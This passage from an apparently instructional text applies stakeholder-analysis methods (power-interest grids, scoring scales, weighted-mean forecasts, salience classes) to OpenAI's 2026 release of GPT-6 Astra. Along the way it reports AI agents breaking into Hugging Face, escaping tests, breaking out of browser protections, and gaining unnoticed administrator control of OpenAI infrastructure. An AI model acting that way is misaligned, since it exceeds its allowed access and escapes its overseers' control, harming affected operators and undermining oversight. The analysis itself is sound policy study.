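Open models are another case where a company's principles and its revenue favor the same position. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying the developer. Anthropic did not sign a 2026 letter supporting such models. According to Willison, the company cited the risk of cyber and biological attacks and called for action against rivals who train their models on its outputs, though it denied ever seeking a ban. Open models are hard to recall if they prove dangerous, and they also undercut Anthropic's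 prices. We can't tell from its statement how much each reason mattered to the company.

### Staff

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

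The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. The list then had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total soon passed 1,300. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduced a slightly later count that compared the signatures with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn. By that estimate, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's.

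Signing rates are an unreliable measure of how worried each company's employees are. Anthropic's rate was three times OpenAI's, but Amodei and several of his co-founders had signed, so Anthropic employees could sign without annoying their boss. Altman was not among the leading OpenAI signatories, though OpenAI endorsed the letter and its chief scientist signed. The LinkedIn totals also include sales and office staff. The 90% or more who didn't sign may have disagreed, been on holiday, or never seen the letter.

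Anonymity is another clue. In the 28 July copy of the letter, 267 of the signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, although two of the largest employers publicly backed it. Some who withheld their names presumably expected trouble with managers, colleagues or future employers. Others may just dislike publicity.

A signature shows agreement with the least that the text can mean. Seventy signatories left comments, and these reveal how far apart they were:

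- Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down".
- His colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option.
- Micah Carroll of OpenAI raised the possibility of an indefinite international ban on AI development.
- Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing while competitors advanced.
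- Joseph Krisciunas, another OpenAI employee, called his support conflicted, because he feared that companies would capture the regulator.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, criticised the letter for playing down the danger and using ambiguous phrases. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it wise, because it brought in people who would not have signed a stronger text. Both can be right, but the vague wording that made the letter a success also makes it poor evidence of what any one signatory wants.

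Resignation is better evidence because it costs more. Jacob Coxon, who is listed on the letter among Anthropic's staff, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested, and he probably wouldn't have given up that much money for a view he didn't hold. But this is evidence about only one person at Anthropic, and he left after Astra came out.

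The best public statement of what OpenAI's staff want comes from Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He was writing about development, not release terms. Brandon Houghton, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, came closest to addressing release terms when he warned that rules covering only public models could push the best capabilities into private systems for a chosen few, and so "slow access without slowing the frontier".

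### Investors and suppliers

Investors want their shares to rise in value, and for most of them that means more revenue soon. A serious incident could wipe out part of that value, so they also have an interest in safeguards, up to the point where safeguards lose more sales than they protect. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while conceding that safety might not keep up. The filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders have little reason to price in such a catastrophe, perhaps because share prices would matter little if it happened.

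Cloud companies' interests are harder to identify, because many of these companies both supply AI developers and compete with them. Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and warns that they might favour their own models. It has promised Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. A supplier with a contract like that might want its customer's model to do a bit worse, but it would lose money if the customer went bankrupt. Musk's SpaceXAI also competes with Anthropic and expects to be one of its largest suppliers, so Musk had a financial interest in Anthropic when he said publicly that Dario Amodei was right.

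Amazon's agreement to sell Astra shows that it could live with OpenAI's terms. It doesn't show whether Amazon would have preferred looser ones.

### Governments

A government wants to prevent attacks, gain the growth that AI may bring, and stay ahead of rival countries. The US executive branch acted on all three interests within one summer. It restricted Anthropic's models and held up GPT-5.6 on security grounds. In September President Trump rejected a slowdown because, as Alberto quotes him, "whoever wins AI wins". These actions conflict less than they seem to, because limiting who can use a dangerous function does little to hold back American research, while a slowdown would hold it back. If so, Washington probably liked OpenAI's terms for Astra, which kept the model on sale but limited its cyber functions to a few users.

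Congress has no single position. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat and one of 435 members of the House, supported the staff letter on 4 August and called for clear, mandatory rules, according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). On the day Astra came out, the state legislators behind the three laws they consider strongest called the recent incidents "a warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). State legislators want safer AI and also want to keep the right to regulate it, so they have a reason to resist pre-emption even in an otherwise strong federal bill.

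In February 2025 the British government made an announcement that reflected the tension between its security and growth goals. It renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security, and announced a partnership with Anthropic to use AI in public services. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus, to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, and presented the change as a help to European business. It kept the main duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August, so an analyst of the Astra release should not read the delay as a sign that the Commission had stopped caring about models like Astra.

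Chinese sources need particular care, since outsiders often treat anything published in China as the government's view. The *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, attacked Amodei's proposal as an attempt to exclude China from AI governance. Two months later the World Internet Conference recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, fixing thresholds in advance, and having the means to shut a system down. Contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent took part. But the text states that it represents no individual, institution or country, so nobody can cite it as Huawei's position, only as evidence that Chinese companies were willing to be associated with these ideas.

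### Researchers and evaluators

Researchers who study frontier models need access to the models, funding, and enough independence that people believe their results. These needs conflict. An evaluator who publishes findings that embarrass a developer may lose access to its models, and one who takes developers' money has to convince others that it didn't influence the results.

Hardly any developer objects to evaluators in principle. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that even Zuckerberg called independent evaluators best practice and wanted a "larger and more diverse ecosystem" of them. The disagreement is over what evaluators may see and who picks them. Amodei offered them the same kind of access as an employee. By November, thezvi judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had fully delivered it, because they had trade secrets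 to protect. Under Anthropic's proposal for legislation, developers would engage their own evaluators, and government and industry would set standards for who qualifies. AI Now's proposal would give auditors full access to data and make the audits public.

Evaluators would gain work from a law requiring their services. This financial interest belongs in the register next to their arguments, but it is no reason to ignore them. Evaluators also disagree about Astra. An evaluator with access before release could accept tight limits, while a university researcher who studies cyber attacks might find that the public version refuses to help.

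### Customers and cyber defenders

Most customers want a capable, reliable model. Their purchases are better evidence of what they want than their opinions are. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi attributed partly to customers' dislike of how long Anthropic kept their Fable data and partly to the appeal of Astra. If that is right, customers consider a model's terms as well as its abilities, and they will switch providers. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for weeks, customers also saw that a government can switch off a tool their business depends on.

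Defenders want the advanced cyber functions because whoever finds a flaw first can either fix it or exploit it. A security team that can't use the best model may search for flaws more slowly than an attacker who has bypassed the model's limits. OpenAI partly accepted this argument when it set up a separate access tier for defenders.

Vetting affects defenders differently. A large security firm has staff to fill in the forms, so it gets the restricted functions and gains an advantage over smaller competitors that don't. It might therefore like the limits. A hospital with old software has nobody to apply for the functions or use them. It mostly needs its suppliers to fix their products before anyone attacks.

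### The public

Surveys are the main evidence of what the public wants, but their results apply only to the question asked. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned and 10% were more excited. The question measures a general mood, so it can't separate concern about deepfakes, jobs or children's homework from concern about cyber attacks.

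In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should prioritize keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or developing AI as fast as possible, even if that means fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose rules and 9% chose speed.

Sampling error is small compared with a gap like that. For a simple random sample of 3,128, the margin at 95% confidence is at most 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 3,128), or about 1.8 percentage points, and a little more after weighting. Wording can move answers much further. Gallup's question presented speed as requiring people to give up something that sounds good, and it did not mention China or a medicine that rules might delay. A pollster who raised those drawbacks would probably get a smaller majority for rules.

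Both surveys came more than a year before Astra, and before agents broke into Hugging Face, so they can serve only as background for 2026. They also covered only Americans, while OpenAI sells its models to much of the world. A survey for the Astra decision would describe the three options neutrally, give one drawback of each, and put them in random order. It could show half the respondents a sentence about defenders who need the functions and the other half a sentence about attackers who would abuse them. If the two halves answered very differently, most people would not have had a settled position to measure, and the analyst should say so.

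### The cases for slower and for faster

Anyone who assigns positions ought to be able to state each side's case so that its holders would accept it.

People who want to go slower think safety researchers now have dangerous behaviour to study. Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about such behaviour. Today's models deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study how this happens and how to stop it. He believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote beside his signature that safety teams have to rush every few months to head off new risks, and will eventually face a problem that needs more time. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with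 hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

That forecast assumes that abilities grow while misbehaviour stays about the same, and he gives no calculation for it. OpenAI reported that Astra strayed outside its task less than its predecessor did, but each time could do more harm, so the better behaviour only partly answers him.

People who want faster release argue that delay does harm. A developer still uses a model that it holds back, so delay gives a few companies, and whoever they choose, an ability that others lack. This is close to what Houghton feared, and it is why Zuckerberg wants the power of advanced AI spread widely. Delay also leaves defenders less time to prepare and makes patients wait longer for treatments. Amodei gives a persuasive example: his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. And if a less careful company or country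 catches up during the delay, the careful developer has lost its lead and the world is no safer.

This case is weaker for cyber functions than for AI in general. An attacker needs only one serious flaw, so defenders have to fix them all, and small organisations fix things slowly. The value of limiting Astra therefore depends largely on how soon attackers would get a similar model elsewhere. If it takes a month, the limits mostly inconvenience honest customers, but if it takes a year, suppliers could repair a lot of software in the meantime, provided they have the tools to find the flaws. On 3 September, nobody knew how long it would take. People who disagreed about Astra's terms were often disagreeing about this, so an analyst may learn more by asking for their estimates than by asking whether they support AI safety.

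### The entries for Astra

The table gives each actor's interest in the release terms and its position by 3 September, as far as the evidence supports one. "Inferred" means that the position is based on the actor's interest or earlier behaviour, rather than on a statement about Astra.

| Actor | Interest in the terms | Position by 3 September |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leadership and board | Revenue, reputation, avoiding another breach | Limited functions, because they chose them |
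| OpenAI's safety and research staff | Time to test, a say in decisions, the company's success | Unknown on the terms; some wanted tools to slow development |
| Investors and cloud distributors | Sales, less risk of lawsuits and attacks | Limited functions acceptable, inferred from Amazon's agreement to sell |
| Rival developers | Customers who leave OpenAI, fear of similar limits | Unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute | Access to models, evidence on national security | Unknown |
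| US executive branch | Security without losing the lead | Limited functions, inferred from its treatment of GPT-5.6 |
| US Congress | Avoiding blame, keeping control of future law | Divided |
| European Commission | Compliance with the AI Act, European growth | Unknown |
| Independent evaluators and researchers | Access, funding, independence | Divided, inferred |
| Customers, including cyber defenders | A useful and reliable model | Divided, inferred; some defenders wanted more functions |
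| Operators of systems harmed in testing | Monitoring that works | Limited functions or delay, inferred |
| General public | Protection from attacks, benefits of AI | Nobody had asked them about these options |

Four of the entries begin with "unknown". Filling them with guesses based on each actor's general reputation would make the chart more persuasive, but the guesses would get numbers in the next step, and people would then forget that they were guesses.

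## Scoring power, interest and position

The commonest chart in stakeholder analysis plots each actor's power over a decision against its interest in the outcome. Some textbooks call it Mendelow's matrix, after a version from 1991 that The Open University's *Power versus interest* cites. Bryson (2004), in *Stakeholder Identification and Analysis Techniques*, divides the chart into four boxes, with names that he takes from the management scholars Colin Eden and Fran Ackermann:

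- Players have power and a strong interest. The usual advice to managers is to work closely with them.
- Subjects have a strong interest but little power. Managers may need to protect them, and they can gain power by joining forces.
- Context setters have power but little direct interest. Managers should keep an eye on them, since they could stop a plan if they began to care about it.
- The crowd has little of either, and most managers spend little time on it.

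This advice is for someone running a project who wants it to succeed. Someone who wants to know whom a release could hurt should start with the subjects.

Bryson uses "interest" in the political sense of having something at stake. A student who reads every article about Astra may have little interest in its release terms, while the manager of a hospital that runs old software has a lot, even if she has never heard of the model.

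To make the chart, a group writes each actor's name on a sticky label. A facilitator puts the labels on a large sheet, and the group moves them around until everyone accepts the result. The arguments are useful because people have to explain their placements, such as why Congress belongs on the low-power side. But the finished sheet doesn't record those explanations, so a colleague who missed the meeting can't tell whether a label's place reflects evidence or the opinion of the most senior person in the room.

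Powerful bodies often turn out to be context setters. Atashbahar, Akbari Sari and colleagues (2021, *Integrated early childhood development policy in Iran*) asked 40 policymakers, researchers and service providers to score the bodies that affect policy for young children, and 30 did. The respondents gave the parliament and the Planning and Budget Organization, which allocates the money, high scores for power but fairly low scores for interest. They rated families and charities high on interest and fairly low on power. A campaigner using these scores would probably focus on the budget office, since families already care.

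The grid doesn't show whether an actor is for or against the plan. Demir, Bryde and colleagues (2015), in *Three dimensional stakeholder analysis*, warn that this can mislead managers in construction, where the grid is the most common tool of its kind. The grid puts a powerful ally and a powerful opponent in the same box, and the standard advice is the same for both. They add a third dimension, attitude, which is close to what this analysis calls position.

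### Scales for the scores

Labels such as "high power" leave each analyst to decide what power is. *Enhancing the use of stakeholder analysis for policy implementation research* (Balane, Palafox and colleagues, 2020) found 16 health studies from 2009 to 2019 that defined their terms. The studies broadly agreed on what power, interest and position mean, but had no standard way to measure them. Only 7 of the 15 studies of real cases explained exactly what they had assessed. Some looked at money or legal mandates, and others at whether anyone listened to the actor in meetings.

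Balane and colleagues then wrote their own scales. Three health policy experts criticised a draft, and the team tried out the next version on a Philippine programme against conditions such as high blood pressure. They interviewed 18 people and held a workshop where nine participants scored 14 actors. The final scales are these:

| Characteristic | What the scores mean |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0 unaware of the policy; 1 has heard of it; 2 knows how it works in practice; 3 also understands the reasons for it |
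| Interest | 0 no priority and no effect on the actor; 1 no priority and little effect; 2 a priority with a moderate effect; 3 part of the actor's core mission with a large effect |
| Power | 1 controls one or two sources of power; 2 controls two or three; 3 controls three or four |
| Position | 1 strong opponent; 2 moderate opponent; 3 neutral; 4 moderate supporter; 5 strong supporter |

Power has four sources. Authority comes from law or rank, and includes the indirect ability to create incentives for others. Money means control of funds. Expertise is the capacity to produce and interpret information. Leadership is the ability to build alliances, motivate others and shape opinion, and can come from a charismatic individual. Balane and colleagues added leadership after an expert objected that their draft covered only top-down power. Health workers can undermine a policy by refusing to work,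 though they would be rated low in power on most charts. OpenAI's staff used similar power in 2023, when they threatened to leave and got their chief executive back.

The workshop participants disagreed about whether to score the power an actor has or the power it uses. A ministry might have money and legal authority but do nothing with them. They agreed that the power score should cover only potential power, which rests on resources, and that the position score should show how far the actor uses it. On this scale, "neutral" means that the actor does not act for or against the policy, whatever it thinks privately. Separate scores help an analyst find powerful actors who are doing nothing, who are the most worth recruiting or worrying about. If the scores were combined, a powerful but inactive actor and a weak but active one could both get a 2.

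Knowledge has its own scale because people who have never heard of a policy seem to have no interest in it. Balane and colleagues define interest partly by the effect an actor perceives, so the hospital with old software could score 0 for interest. The Astra scores below instead use the effect the release terms would have on an actor, whether or not the actor knows about it.

The scales have two other problems, both in how they score power. The ranges overlap, so an actor with two sources of power could get a 1 or a 2. The power scale also starts at 1, so an actor with no source gets the same score as an actor with one. This does little harm on a chart but matters in a calculation.

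### Three ways of scoring the same actors

Balane and colleagues use short scales, but other analysts score actors from 1 to 10 or rank them against each other. Clausen, Hansen and colleagues (2020) tried three methods on the same 28 actors in *Stakeholder analysis with regard to a recent European restriction proposal on microplastics*. The European Chemicals Agency had proposed restricting tiny plastic particles that companies add to products on purpose. The team judged each actor's importance (how much it had at stake) and its influence on the decision, once in words from low to high, once on a scale from 1 to 10, and once by ranking the actors from 1 to 28.

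The overall patterns were almost identical. Small companies, for example, had a lot at stake but hardly any influence, scoring 10 and 1 on the numerical scale and 26 and 1 in the ranking. The agreement is less reassuring because the same people used the same arguments all three times. Clausen and colleagues acknowledge this and expect bigger differences between separate teams. A later step covers how far raters agree.

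Some details did change. Large companies scored 8 out of 10 for influence, while two oil industry associations, a food safety authority and a pharmaceutical body each scored 7. The ranking placed all four above the large companies. This doesn't affect the broad pattern, but it would matter to a lobbyist choosing whom to call first.

Each method also has its own distortions. Ranking doesn't allow ties, and it puts one actor at the top and another at the bottom even if all of them have moderate influence. The 1-to-10 scale produces so many ties that the team moved some labels by half a point to keep them apart. The team suggests a 1-to-100 scale for finer detail, but nobody could justify giving OpenAI's investors a 64 rather than a 63. For Astra, the evidence supports about a three-point scale at most.

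### Evidence for each source of power

An actor's resources count only if it could have used them to influence the focal decision. Google has money and expertise, but it could not use them to change the terms on which its competitor OpenAI released a model. The power scores below are therefore based on how many sources of power each actor could have used to influence OpenAI's choice by 3 September 2026. An actor with no sources or one scores 1, an actor with two scores 2, and an actor with three or four scores 3. The analyst may give a different score but must give a reason.

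OpenAI's leadership had the direct authority, since it made the decision under its own rules. Of the other actors, the US executive branch had the most, as it had shown that summer with Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports Altman as saying that Astra had been through a voluntary White House review and that officials had asked for no changes to its safety measures. Washington may have had little influence on the terms, or OpenAI may have chosen terms it expected Washington to accept, in which case the government had a lot of influence without using it. The executive branch gets a 3 because it had potential power in either case.

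The Associated Press reported that on 29 September OpenAI and five other companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord came too late to affect the score.

The European Commission is harder to score. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, ten days before the Astra release.

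The Commission was still at the start of its procedure, however. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, saying in November that requests for information always come first and that investigations can follow. By then the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that escaped from tests. She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, so its expertise lagged behind its legal powers. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies for December or January. It added that the investigations could increase tensions with the United States, whose president accuses the EU of using its technology laws against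 American companies.

There is also a dispute about how far the law reaches. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official saying that the rules do not apply while a company is testing a model, unless the model gets out and affects the EU market. This limit matters for the Hugging Face breach, but not much for the Astra release, because a model on sale in Europe is no longer only in testing. The Commission could not realistically have stopped the launch, but OpenAI had to expect trouble afterwards if the terms looked careless. Counting sources of power would give the Commission a 1, but it gets a 2 because its single source, the right to restrict a product, is worth more than most.

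Congress could hold hearings but could not pass a law in time, so it gets a 1. American states had slightly more power. California's SB 53 was already in force and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though that is small next to the European maximum for a company as large as OpenAI. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 2027. According to Virkkunen, several states were investigating by November. An analyst who added the states as a thirteenth row could reasonably give them a 1 for early September.

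Investors and cloud companies get their power from money, because a frontier model needs far more computing than OpenAI owns. A cloud company could in principle refuse to run a model, but long contracts make this hard, and the suppliers need OpenAI's money too. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to spend $38 billion on Amazon's cloud over seven years. Competition between suppliers weakens each of them further. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI and Microsoft in April scrapped an exclusivity clause that was to end once OpenAI's systems matched humans at most tasks. After that, Microsoft had less to bargain with. The row still gets a 2, for money and for the indirect authority of a large shareholder or supplier.

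Customers also have money, but they are spread out. One subscriber who cancels makes no difference, while a large security firm can complain directly to OpenAI and in public. Customers get a 2, mostly because of the larger firms.

Most of the expertise about Astra was inside OpenAI. OpenAI reported that the model had broken out of a web browser's protections and run commands on the computer underneath. Outsiders could learn of such a result only if the company told them or let them test the model. This expertise gave OpenAI's safety staff power, since executives who overruled them would have had to explain why. But the staff didn't see everything. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach a week after it happened. According to Yeni Şafak, an experimental version of Astra also gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure during testing,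 and the staff didn't notice immediately. Their expertise and their record of acting together give them a score of 2.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the independent evaluators each get a 1 because they had expertise but depended on OpenAI for early access. Rival developers also get a 1 because they could offer customers a less restricted model, which gave them a form of indirect authority.

Hugging Face had a different kind of power. Everybody in the industry was discussing the attack on it, so a public complaint from it would have got attention. That is a form of leadership, and it earns a 1. The breach itself influenced OpenAI a great deal, but Hugging Face didn't choose to be breached. The general public had no source of power that it could have used in 27 days, so it gets a 1, the lowest score.

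### The grid for Astra

The scores are illustrative judgements from public statements. Interest runs from 0 to 3 and measures how differently the options would leave each actor.

| Actor | Usable sources of power | Power | Interest | Reason for the interest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leadership and board | All four | 3 | 3 | Revenue and reputation depend on the terms |
| OpenAI's safety and research staff | Expertise, leadership | 2 | 2 | Time to test, blame if safeguards fail |
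| Investors and cloud distributors | Money, indirect authority | 2 | 2 | Sales on one side, lawsuits and attacks on the other |
| Rival developers | Indirect authority | 1 | 2 | Customers to win, similar limits to fear |
| UK AI Security Institute | Expertise | 1 | 2 | National security |
| US executive branch | Authority, expertise, leadership | 3 | 2 | Attacks at home, the lead abroad |
| US Congress | Indirect authority | 1 | 1 | Blame after an incident, little else |
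| European Commission | Authority | 2 | 1 | Its job is much the same under every option |
| Independent evaluators and researchers | Expertise | 1 | 2 | Whether the public version helps with research |
| Customers, including cyber defenders | Money, leadership | 2 | 2 | Small for most, large for defenders |
| Operators of systems harmed in testing | Leadership | 1 | 3 | They have already suffered one attack |
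| General public | None | 1 | 2 | Attacks would hurt some people badly |

Counting a 2 or a 3 as high gives this grid:

| | Low power | High power |
|---|---|---|
| High interest | Subjects: rival developers, UK AI Security Institute, independent evaluators and researchers, operators of systems harmed in testing, general public | Players: OpenAI's leadership and board, OpenAI's safety and research staff, investors and cloud distributors, US executive branch, customers |
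| Low interest | Crowd: US Congress | Context setters: European Commission |

The cutoff for a high score is a choice. If only a 3 counted as high, only OpenAI's leadership would remain players, the US executive branch would become a context setter, and the investors, staff and customers would join the crowd. Conclusions that depend on an actor whose box changes with the cutoff are less reliable. Hugging Face and the other harmed operators stay in the same box under both cutoffs, so the conclusion that they had a lot at stake and little say is fairly safe.

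The scores in the grid also change over time. The Commission's low interest score reflects early September. By November it was asking OpenAI detailed questions about escaped agents, and its interest in a decision about those agents would score a 3.

### From scores to a forecast

Political scientists who study negotiations use similar scores to predict outcomes. They need a third number, the issue weight, which is how much an actor cares about this issue compared with its other concerns. An actor's issue weight can differ from its interest. The US executive branch had a stake in the Astra terms, but it was also dealing with trade, wars and an election campaign, so its issue weight here is 1.

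They also need positions on a line. The five-point scale from opponent to supporter won't do, because a security firm that wants more cyber functions and an attack victim that wants a delay would both count as moderate opponents of OpenAI's terms, although they want to move them in opposite directions. For Astra the line runs from 0 to 100:

- 0: no release
- 33: vetted organisations only
- 67: general release without the advanced cyber functions
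- 100: full release

The forecast is a weighted mean of the positions. An actor pulls the result towards its own position in proportion to its power times its issue weight:

outcome = sum of (power × issue weight × position) ÷ sum of (power × issue weight)

The evidence supports a position for only seven of the twelve actors, and most of those positions are inferred. Divided actors get a score between those of their camps. Customers, for example, get 83, between those who are happy with the limits and those who want everything allowed.

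| Actor | Power | Issue weight | Power × issue weight | Position | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leadership and board | 3 | 3 | 9 | 67 | 603 |
| Investors and cloud distributors | 2 | 2 | 4 | 67 | 268 |
| US executive branch | 3 | 1 | 3 | 67 | 201 |
| US Congress | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Independent evaluators and researchers | 1 | 3 | 3 | 67 | 201 |
| Customers, including cyber defenders | 2 | 2 | 4 | 83 | 332 |
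| Operators of systems harmed in testing | 1 | 3 | 3 | 33 | 99 |
| Total | | | 27 | | 1,754 |

The result is 1,754 ÷ 27, or about 65. The nearest option on the line is general release without the advanced cyber functions, which is what OpenAI chose.

This exercise can show how changes in the scores affect the result, but it isn't evidence that the method works, because the scorer already knew the outcome. OpenAI's leadership, which carries a third of the total weight, gets 67 because it picked that option. A real test would need scores written down before OpenAI announced the terms on 1 September.

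| Change | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 65 |
| US executive branch has power 2 instead of 3 | 65 |
| US executive branch wants vetted organisations only | 61 |
| OpenAI's leadership wants vetted organisations only | 54 |
| Leave out customers | 62 |
| Leave out OpenAI's leadership | 64 |
| Add the five actors without a position, all at 0 | 43 |
| Add the five actors without a position, all at 100 | 77 |

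Small changes to power scores make almost no difference to the result, because nearly every actor in the calculation has a position score close to 67. Changing a position score matters more. Analysts would therefore do better here to find out what the actors want than to argue, as they tend to, about who is powerful.

The five missing actors are OpenAI's staff, rival developers, the UK AI Security Institute, the European Commission and the public. Their issue weights are 3, 2, 3, 1 and 1, and including them raises the total from 27 to 41. The scores of 43 and 77 are extremes because they assume all five wanted the same thing, which nobody thinks. But 43 is closer to "vetted organisations only" than to what happened, so the forecast of 65 depends partly on leaving out actors whose views are unknown.

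A deeper problem is that the formula treats the decision-maker as the participant with the most weight in a negotiation. In the row for OpenAI's leadership, if the leadership had wanted to sell only to vetted organisations, the formula would have given 54, which is still nearer to general release. But no customer or investor could have forced OpenAI to sell the model more widely. When one company can make a decision alone, it makes more sense to start from what that company wants and ask how much trouble the others could cause it.

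The arithmetic also requires a 3 to mean three times as much power as a 1, but Balane and colleagues' scale only ranks actors. If each step tripled an actor's power, so that the scores were 1, 3 and 9, the forecast would be 67 instead of 65. With the five missing actors at 0, it would be 50 instead of 43, which is halfway between two options. Anyone who publishes such a forecast should try at least one other spacing of the scores.

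### How the formula did on European laws

The weighted mean has a better record in the setting it was designed for. In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Thomson, Stokman and colleagues tested competing models on 162 disputed issues from 66 proposed EU laws. For each issue, experts placed the member states, the Commission and the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100 and estimated how much each cared. The measure of power came from the EU's voting rules. Christopher Achen, who compared the models in the same book, found that the weighted mean was among the most accurate and beat more elaborate models that followed the legislative procedure step by step.

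It still missed by more than 20 points on average. Neighbouring options on the Astra line are about 33 points apart, so an error of 17 points is enough to pick the wrong one when the truth lies exactly on an option. With a typical error of 20, a forecast of 65 covers 45 to 85, a range that includes values nearest to three different options. The Astra scores are also less reliable than the European ones, because EU treaties set out how many votes each country has, while the power scores for Astra rest on one analyst's reading of press reports.

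One reason the weighted mean does well in Brussels is that it minimises the actors' total weighted dissatisfaction, if each actor's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and its position. The total is the sum of each actor's dissatisfaction multiplied by its power and issue weight, and setting the derivative of this sum to zero gives the weighted mean. Achen showed that bargainers would end up close to the same point if failing to agree would be very bad for all of them. Under a standard theory of bargaining, they choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains compared with no deal. When no deal is terrible, everyone gains a lot from any agreement, and maximising this product is then nearly the same as minimising the weighted dissatisfaction.

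EU governments roughly fit that description, because they have to work together again next month and most of them dislike leaving a law unfinished. OpenAI and the other eleven actors don't fit it, because OpenAI could release Astra without anyone's agreement, except perhaps the US government's. The formula might suit a treaty on AI or a federal bill better than a product launch.

Koenig and Proksch (2006) criticize the approach even for the EU, arguing that member states agree on package deals before they vote. A country gives way on an issue it cares little about in return for support on one it cares about more. A formula that handles each issue separately can't capture this. Such deals are likely in AI policy too. A developer might offer evaluators deeper access if a government drops a limit on sales, and an analyst who scored only the limit would struggle to explain the result. Deals between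 two actors can also hurt third parties, who then try to undo them.

The poor results of the procedural models may be fixable, since the models did better in later work that treated failure to agree as a bad outcome. But they are more sensitive to data errors than the weighted mean is, which would be a serious drawback for Astra, where most of the data is inferred.

A model can also predict the final outcome correctly and be wrong about every shift in the actors' positions. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson pointed out in *Bargaining in the European Union* (2004) that researchers had tested bargaining models only by comparing forecasts with final decisions, although the models describe how individual actors shift their positions. A campaigner who uses the scores for planning might ask whether persuading Washington would have changed OpenAI's terms. To answer, she needs to know how one actor's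 position affects another's, and she can't learn that from an accurate average.

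## Classing actors by power, legitimacy and urgency

The power-interest grid puts Hugging Face and OpenAI's rivals in the same box, because both had a stake in the Astra terms and little power over them. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, while a rival that loses customers to a better product has no grounds for complaint. *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) separates such cases. It classes stakeholders by whether they have power, legitimacy and urgency, and uses the classes to predict salience, the priority managers give to a stakeholder's claim.

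They were trying to fix a weakness in Freeman's broad definition, which doesn't help to explain why managers answer some people and ignore others.

### Three attributes and seven classes

Power in this model is the ability to make a company do something it would not otherwise do. Mitchell, Agle and Wood took three kinds of power from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. Coercive power uses force, threats or lawsuits. Utilitarian power grants or withholds resources, such as money or computing. Normative power works through symbols, such as prestige or public shame.

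An actor has legitimacy if people generally accept its claim as proper under the law, a contract or shared norms. Later writers consider the legitimacy of the actor, its claim and its behaviour separately, as *Taking stock of the stakeholder salience tradition* (Khurram, Pestre and Charreire Petit, 2019) explains. For example, a hacker who breaks into a bank to expose a real flaw has a legitimate claim but uses an illegal method.

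A claim is urgent only if it is both time-sensitive, so that delay is unacceptable to the actor, and important to the actor. A journalist who wants a comment within the hour has a deadline, but her claim isn't urgent because she can publish without the comment.

Three yes-or-no attributes give seven combinations with at least one yes. The examples here are invented.

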